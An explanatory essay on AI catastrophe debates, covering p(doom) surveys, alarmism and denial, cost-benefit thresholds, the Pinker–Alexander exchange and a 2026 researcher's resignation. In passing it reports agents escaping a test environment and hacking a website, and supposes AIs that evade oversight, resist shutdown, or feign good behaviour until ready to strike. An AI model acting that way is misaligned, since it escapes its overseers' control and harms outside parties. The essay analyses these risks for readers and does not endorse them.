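# The pessimism trap: discussing severe AI risks without denial or fatalism

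## What is being warned about, and the two ways a warning can fail

People who discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use "pessimism trap" loosely for two opposite ways of responding badly to a warning. Some listeners refuse to consider the danger, often because the account sounds too dark to be serious, while others accept the whole account and give up. The warnings concern severe AI outcomes: human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death from AI or its misuse.

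Such warnings, once made at the margins of the field, now come from inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results and asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow it deliberately. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of US adults held that view and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human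 control.

### The routes to catastrophe

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, sorts experts' fears into two broad paths. On the first, people lose control of a very capable AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down, perhaps after helping to build more powerful versions of itself faster than its makers can follow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the underlying argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI. The argument is that most goals are easier to reach with more resources, humans are using many of those resources, and a system indifferent to humans could destroy them as a side effect of pursuing its goals. On the second path, people use AI as a weapon, for example to make biological or chemical weapons or to bring down the infrastructure a country depends on.

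Another route is the concentration of power, in which AI gives a government or a small group the means to rule without anyone else's cooperation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveys a standing panel of AI experts about this risk. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A dictator is still a human in control, so this route ends in a severe outcome only if the regime kills on a huge scale or lets its machines take over from it. Humans could also lose control slowly, which the researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. The economy, the state and other systems would each drift away from human influence without anything ever seizing power.

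Most of these warnings concern AI systems that do not exist yet. As Scribner notes, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of the evidence, judged that AI at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

### p(doom) and what experts estimate

Insiders summarize all this in one figure, p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a severe outcome. Well-known people's figures cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at under 0.01%. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), is at 46%, Yoshua Bengio, another machine learning pioneer, is at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is at 10–25%. In September 2026, Neel Nanda of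 Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post).

Lists like this select for people with something striking to say, so surveys are a better place to look. The largest with detailed published results, reported in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance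 to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a narrower question: how likely is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years? The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel also considered a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62% and members of the public at 35%, so the comparison doesn't support the assumption that the public has been frightened into expecting worse outcomes than experts do.

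People who already care about AI risk may be more likely to answer surveys about it, which would skew the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a close variant of the 2023 question before the event began, with a median in the 40–60% band. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which may help explain the high median, but the wording also differed slightly and two years had passed. There is less reason to suspect this bias in the 2023 survey. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same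 5% median as everyone else.

A harder problem is that the answers depend on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked for the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years. The same survey yielded a date of 2047 for machines that can do every task but 2116 for machines that can do every job, although the two achievements are close to identical. People whose forecasts move by decades with the phrasing are unlikely to have a precise probability of extinction in mind. The answers are also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

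"Doom" also has no fixed meaning. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, and others, as Scribner points out, include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Time limits also get lost. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which would make the claim much more extreme.

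Shendruk's main complaint is that no data support these figures and that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. Some of the people who supply the figures would agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave 10–20% on CNN in August 2026 and said in the same interview that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives his estimate as 50%. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, concedes that its results are rough but argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology is already a bet on how it will turn out. It adds that the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

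That second point seems about right. The numbers show that a large share of informed people do not regard the risk as negligible, but they do not establish whether it is 5% or 20%. Collecting more answers of the same kind will not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers, but those models learned from human writing and may well be repeating what people have already said.

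### Three camps

Scholars of the debate tend to find three groups in it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one manifesto from each. The first group stresses catastrophe, and its manifesto is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects an AI smarter than humans to wipe them out unless governments halt or strictly control its development. The second group, the accelerationists, wants faster development. Its manifesto is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an enemy. The third group stresses harms that AI already does, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers, and its manifesto is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

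"Doomer" is a usually hostile word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, though some people use it only for those who think one is inevitable. "Boomer" is its counterpart for AI enthusiasts.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups treat the path of AI as already settled, and that some critics of present harms become fatalistic too, because they see those harms as too deeply rooted for regulation to fix. Their own reading of the texts only half supports this. MIRI wants an international "off switch" and DAIR wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems, and neither demand makes sense from people who think the future is fixed.

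*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what, rather than in their values. The researchers studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many leading figures in AI have appeared. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises and had human coders check a sample. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual, with countermeasures arriving alongside each new danger, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent machine is as impossible as perpetual motion and that a failure would leave no second chance. One podcast is a narrow sample, and what people say on air may differ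 from what motivates them. Still, if the finding holds, evidence could in principle shift this disagreement in a way that it could not shift a clash of values.

The camps also overlap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The percentages are rough because only about one in ten of those invited replied, but the two views are compatible, since a person can think the warnings are exaggerated and still think the danger is worth working on.

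### Refusing to look, and giving up

Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely. A patient with a tumour is pessimistic if she thinks it will probably kill her. She may be right, and she may still think an operation would help. Alarmism is stating a danger with more confidence or severity than the evidence supports, as when a doctor tells a patient she has cancer because of a shadow on a scan. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, so a fatalistic patient cancels the operation.

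The other failure is denial, like that of a patient who leaves the hospital's letter unopened. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls the habit behind it pessimism aversion. The surgeon can't tell this patient from the fatalistic one, because neither turns up, but they need to hear different things. The patient in denial needs to understand that she is ill, while the fatalistic patient already understands this and needs to know that treatment could change the result.

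A p(doom) does not separate these cases, because it leaves out what action could achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but believes a treaty would cut it to 5% is not a fatalist, while someone at 5% who believes nothing could change it is. Christiano's forecast is very pessimistic, but he is not a fatalist. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, which would be pointless if he thought the outcome was already settled.

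A listener can avoid both failures without being as alarmed as Christiano. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who had left mathematical research for AI safety, invited him to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on the problem. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it seriously. He also calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The calculation holds only if the risk is at least that large and work can reduce it, and a person can accept both conditions without having settled on a p(doom).

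## Alarmism: when the charge is fair

Alarmism means claiming more than the evidence supports, so a listener can judge the charge by comparing what the speaker said with what they could have known at the time. What happened afterwards is a poor guide. Suppose a geologist has good evidence that a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting this year and says so. A quiet year would not make her an alarmist. But if her neighbour has seen only some steam and announces that lava will bury the town by Friday, he is an alarmist even if his prediction comes true.

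People use "alarmism" for almost any warning they dislike. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected labels that critics had attached to worries about AI, including "alarmism", "technopanic", "paranoid" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Most of these describe somebody's state of mind rather than the accuracy of the warning. A 10% chance of an eruption is frightening however calmly a geologist reports it, and that fear is not evidence for or against the estimate.

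A warning can also be right about the danger but too early, as when a volcano erupts four years later than a geologist thought likely. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI may exterminate humanity around 2030, seems to be early in this way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. But someone who moves the date every time it passes is making a forecast that no outcome can contradict, and listeners are entitled to stop trusting that person's confidence.

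Critics need to know the argument for a claim before they can check whether the evidence justifies confidence in it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no standard text sets out the case that AI will destroy the world. They have an interest in the debate, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and they overstate the difficulty of finding the case, since several books make it at length. But the books differ, and a critic who answers one may be told that the real argument is in another.

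The charge of alarmism is fairest when applied to the most extreme estimates. Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.9%, conceded in his 2021 survey that the evidence of risk from future superintelligent systems is weaker than for existing ones, because nobody can test systems that don't exist yet. It is hard to see how such evidence could justify a figure that high. LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% has the same problem in the other direction.

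### Right to warn, and probably wrong

Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage to a town, and a wall that would stop it costs $2 million. Call the loss L, the cost of the precaution C and the probability of the flood p. Without the wall, the town's expected loss is p × L. With the wall, the town pays C and loses nothing more. So the wall is worth building when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

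p > C/L.

Here C/L is 2%. If hydrologists put the chance of a flood at 5%, the town should build, although the flood will probably never come. Twenty towns in the same position would spend $40 million in total and, on average, save one town from $100 million of damage. The other nineteen would see no flood, and some of their residents would accuse the hydrologists of alarmism.

Few precautions work perfectly. If the wall has a one-in-four chance of holding, it prevents a quarter of the expected loss, the threshold rises to 8%, and a 5% risk no longer justifies the expense. If the wall has no chance of holding, no probability is high enough to justify building it, which is the fatalist's position. C also has to include whatever people give up by being careful. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, James Lewis argues that turning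 today's fears into regulation would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. If he is right, C is larger than it looks and the threshold is higher.

The rule can show which disagreements about AI matter in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would be as bad as losing ten years of the world's economic output. A programme of testing, inspection and emergency planning that cost 1% of one year's output would have a threshold of 0.1% if it were sure to work, and 1% if it had a one-in-ten chance of working. A halt to AI development that cost a whole year's output would have a threshold of 10% even if it were sure to work.

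Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That outcome is worse and has no deadline, so the figures do not strictly conflict. Still, someone who believes 4% and someone who believes 10% should both fund the testing programme, and they can save their argument for the question of the halt.

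The rule justifies acting on a low probability, but not inflating the probability to make people act. A hydrologist who believes the chance of a flood is 5% but tells the council that the flood is coming is an alarmist, even though the flood wall is worth building. If the flood doesn't come, the council will have good reason to ignore her next time.

### When the loss is infinite

Extinction would end every future generation as well as the present one, which can seem to make L infinite. C/L would then be zero for any finite cost, so any probability above zero would seem to justify that cost.

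Treating extinction as an infinite loss breaks the calculation. A measure that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would leave the expected loss infinite, so the calculation could no longer be used to distinguish a good precaution from a useless one. Every other scenario that ends in extinction would also get infinite weight. Someone could argue that banning advanced AI would leave humanity without the tools to stop some future plague. Even at one chance in a trillion, that scenario would count for as much as the danger from AI, and it would support the opposite policy. Blaise Pascal's wager has the same problem. He argued that an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite cost of believing in God, but the possibility of a rival god who rewards only unbelievers would support unbelief just as well.

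An infinite L also encourages alarmism, because probabilities of 10% and 0.001% then lead to the same conclusion and nobody needs to ask which is right. The remedy is to use a very large finite number. Gowers's figure of eight billion lives, for instance, is roughly the number of people now alive. Anyone who also counts future people will get a much larger number, and should say how much of it depends on them. For some decisions the size of L hardly matters. If two measures address the same catastrophe and cost the same, the better one is whichever lowers the probability more.

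### The record of failed doomsdays

The most popular reason for calling AI warnings alarmist is that people have predicted the end of the world before. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People have often predicted catastrophes on the scale of a civilisation.
2. Every such prediction that has come due has failed.
3. Warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
4. So warnings about AI will very probably fail too.

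Alarmist predictions are common, and Mueller (2026) collects several in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Lewis adds a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims from the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Morgenthau was an alarmist even judged without hindsight, because nobody in 1979 had evidence that nuclear war was certain.

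The claim that all these predictions failed is shakier. Mueller and Lewis were looking for failed predictions, and even some of the ones they found don't clearly count as failures. The next European war came and killed tens of millions of people, although armies made almost no use of the chemical weapons that had caused much of the fear. Lewis also counts as a failure a pundit's statement in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Covid-19 appeared almost immediately and, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million people in three years. Both speakers overstated the severity, so the charge of alarmism may be fair. But a government that ignored them would have been worse prepared than one that fully believed them.

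Some predicted disasters also failed to happen because people prevented them. Lewis himself calls nuclear war a real existential threat and writes that dismantling arsenals reduced it. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and societies seldom decide to unless someone has warned them. The recovery of the ozone layer, for example, doesn't mean that the warnings about it were false alarms. This defense is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have saved the world. Morgenthau can't claim credit, because he said that nothing would help. Anyone else needs to name the action that people took and show that it reduced the danger.

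Nobody can survive to record a correct forecast of extinction. If the risk of extinction were 1% per century on a hundred planets and 90% on another hundred, historians would still be around a century later on about 99 of the safer planets and 10 of the more dangerous ones. All of them would find that every prediction of their own planet's extinction had failed, so they couldn't work out from that record alone how dangerous their planet was. Most of the surviving historians would be on safer planets, though, and one who knew about both groups might reasonably bet on being among them. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning works for a species that knows of only one planet.

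This reply doesn't apply to most of Mueller's and Lewis's examples, which are wars, famines and pandemics. Those leave plenty of survivors to check whether a prediction came true, so the failed predictions still count as evidence. The reply also removes one reason for thinking that AI isn't dangerous but provides no evidence that it is.

The remaining premise is that AI warnings resemble the old ones. One difference is that Morgenthau was certain, while many people who warn about AI give odds of around 10%. Mueller calls this "cagey" because if everyone is still alive in ten years, the alarmists can claim that they were 90% right. He is correct that a decade without catastrophe could not refute a 10% forecast, but it couldn't show that the forecast was alarmist either. Such forecasts can only be tested in large numbers. If someone makes ten unrelated forecasts at 10% each, there is a 35%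 chance that none comes true even if every one was sound. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are 29 forecasts.

A long run of failed predictions should still lower a listener's estimate of the chance that the next one will come true. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of that chance, 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. After fifty failed doomsdays, it would be about 2%. The rule assumes no prior knowledge of the odds, and a different starting assumption would change the answer. By this estimate, the track record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster, but not to refuse precautions that are worth taking at a 1% risk.

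### Pinker and Alexander

The fullest recent argument over whether AI warnings are alarmist began in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Steven Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to defend his views in a public debate. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has criticised AI doomsday scenarios since at least 2018. He declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), arguing that such debates reward clever put-downs and that bets should concern predictions people can verify. He apologised for any offence but still called most doomer scenarios "preposterous", starting with the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

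Pinker's central objection is that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument does not require omniscience. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a convincing reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to correlate in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting.

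He also criticizes Pinker's record, listing doubts about AI progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 doubts came in a long exchange about whether language models would keep improving as they got larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker more than its abilities did, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Models have since gone from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in mathematics.

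Alexander is more convincing on this point. If a machine can outperform people at most things, it makes little difference whether its intelligence is a single quantity or many. But Pinker's point about experiment still holds. A very clever system that wants to design a weapon or a drug may still have to wait for cells to grow, which would give its enemies or regulators time to act.

Pinker also complains, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that believers in AI doom pile one dubious assumption on another. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes the same complaint in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, arguing that doomsday needs a long series of ifs and that a failure at any point would prevent it. If a story needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of about 11%.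 But three unrelated routes to disaster, each with an 11% chance, would give a total of about 29%. The number of steps in one scenario, such as AI 2027, is therefore weak evidence of the total risk. Critics have to ask how many other routes there are and whether the same precaution would block them all.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about what a machine would want and what it could do to get it. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. The concept of intelligence does not imply such a desire. According to a satirical scorecard by Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Alexander's answer is that trained machines can end up with goals their builders never intended. Pinker takes comfort from AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans supply,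 while Alexander expects humans to hand over control themselves. Human control of those supplies is a real safeguard, but only as long as people choose to keep it.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". That seems a fair comment on their precision, but anyone deciding whether to build the wall still has to treat p as above or below the threshold.

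Pinker's essay is subtitled as an explanation of the difference between AI safety and AI doom, and his stated positions show where he draws the line. He accepts that AI has real dangers and, by Robbins's account, wants it regulated, with safeguards that include liability for harm. He rejects the forecast that a superintelligent machine will exterminate everyone, and thinks that promoting it may be counterproductive. The distinction is useful because it lets people support careful engineering without first agreeing on that forecast, but it is less help in deciding how much care is enough. According to Robbins, Alexander also wants AI regulated rather than banned, at least for now, but he would limit computing power too, and thinks a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours will be necessary if alignment research falls short. Those measures are far more burdensome than liability rules, so they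 need a higher probability of disaster to justify them, and here the line between safety and doom depends on that probability.

Pinker's distinction also explains how he could sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which lists him first. Published in November 2026, it accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, announced that the organisation had signed too. Other signatories include the president of MIRI, which expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone, and a prominent accelerationist. The statement reports Anthropic's warning without endorsing it, and what it calls "reckless" is the company's attempt to amass power, so someone who thinks extinction forecasts are preposterous can sign it without contradiction.

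### Right about capabilities

When Alexander lists Pinker's failed doubts, he too is arguing from a track record: sceptics have kept underestimating AI, so they are probably underestimating it now. There is good evidence for this on capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

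Todd included his own forecasts, most of which were bolder than average:

| What he forecast | His forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
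| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Todd himself gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

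Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in early 2025 that AI as capable as humans might well arrive by 2030. But he reports his own errors, and the scores are easy to check. The scores weaken any case against AI risk that rests on slow progress. They should also raise some people's estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress.

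Todd's results bear on whether very capable AI will arrive, but they do not settle the dispute between Pinker and Alexander, who still disagree widely about what such AI would do. The probability of catastrophe from very capable AI is the probability that it arrives multiplied by the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose someone raises her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2040 from 50% to 90%. If she thinks it would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, her estimate of the overall risk rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. If she thinks that chance would be 40%, her estimate rises from 20% to 36%.

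Mathematics is also the field where Pinker's point about experiment matters least, since a proof needs no laboratory. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. So forecasters who underestimated what AI could do were about right on how quickly it would change the world outside the computer. That could change, but it is a reason not to infer a coming catastrophe from benchmark results.

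Smaller disasters may offer a better test. As Harford explains, AIRO also forecasts losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can observe and which may be informative about larger risks. If such accidents happen more often than forecast, that is evidence for the people giving the warnings. Some of them will answer that a quiet decade would prove nothing, because a dangerous AI would behave well until it was ready to strike, as the one in AI 2027 does. They may be right about that particular danger, but anyone who would treat a run of accidents as confirmation has to treat their absence as at least some reassurance.

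## Whether serious warnings have been dismissed

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord that the building's wiring could start a fire. If he sends an electrician, who finds the wiring sound, he has disputed the content of the warning. If he tells the neighbours that she is hysterical or only wants her rent cut, he has discounted it by label or motive. If he leaves the letter unanswered, he has ignored it. Only the electrician's visit helps anyone find out whether the wiring is safe. The tenant's wish for lower rent might be a good reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't change the risk of fire.

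In this section, dismissing a warning means discounting or ignoring it. Examining a warning and then rejecting it does not count, because that gives it a fair hearing. A critic often responds in more than one of these ways in a single interview.

### From Luddites to doomers

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned that AI could doom humanity. ITIF (2016) had put ten candidates to a month-long public vote, and the alarmists won with 27%, beating campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that had outlawed red light cameras. ITIF singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, though it conceded that neither was really a Luddite. It called their scenarios "sci-fi" without explaining what was wrong with them. ITIF mainly objected that scared politicians and investors would spend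 less on AI, though they have since spent vastly more.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, an editorial in *Nature* responded to widespread discussion of an AI doomsday by telling people to stop talking about it, and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought such fears sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes both articles and notes that the question had reached the White House and Downing Street, and that the British government held a summit on AI safety that November.

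At the February 2025 summit in Paris, newly renamed the AI Action Summit, US vice president J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) lists his four aims as American leadership, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias and more jobs, none of which concerns catastrophe. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him adding that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance did use a dismissive label for safety concerns, but mostly he ignored the warnings by talking about other things.

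That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media). Sacks attacked the company's motive instead of arguing that AI is more predictable than Clark thinks. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

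By 2026 the usual label for people who warned of severe AI risks was "doomer". The word was used on internet forums in the 2000s by people who expected oil to run short and civilisation to collapse, and it later became a name for people who had lost hope about the climate. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has done much to spread it in AI. In January 2026 he said that the "doomer narrative" was "not helpful to society", as TechSpot reported. He also asked what people hoped to gain by describing the end of the world to governments. According to PC Gamer, when an interviewer asked whether the aim was regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know and that doomers said "a lot of very sensible things".

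Huang was less cautious in March. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that scaring people helps doomers raise money and sometimes helps them capture regulators. He also said he was surprised at how deeply doomers were "integrated" into Washington and how much they had affected policymakers, so by his own account the government had been listening. He drew a reasonable distinction between warning people out of real concern and using rhetoric to frighten them, but people use the word "doomer" for both, which obscures the difference.

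### The Coxon affair

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that many senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake.

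Coxon's best-known claim was about what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of over 10% in reply to Coxon. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan, according to Fortune (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Christiano also backed the warning, and that Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said the industry needed to slow down. Even Dario Amodei, who has criticised doomerism, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

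This support shows that the fear was sincere, but not how strong it was, since someone who thinks AI "could" kill everyone might put the chance at 1% or 90%. Hubinger's deadline was also about six years later than Coxon's.

Reports of Coxon's audience differ mainly because the number of views kept rising. Axios' *Scoop* reported 115 million views on 9 September. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported more than 150 million a day later, and paddo reported 169 million by 13 September. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". That fits paddo's statement that Coxon had 28 times as many. For Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, Lichtenberg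 gives about 1 million, but only for the first 48 hours. Some reports mistakenly treated Coxon's views as a count of people, although one person can view a post several times.

Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same before, and suggests that the audience had changed. Most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier that year. In one survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity bills. Forlini adds that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. So the 169 million views are evidence that people were ready to listen, but they don't make Coxon more likely to be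 right than Leike.

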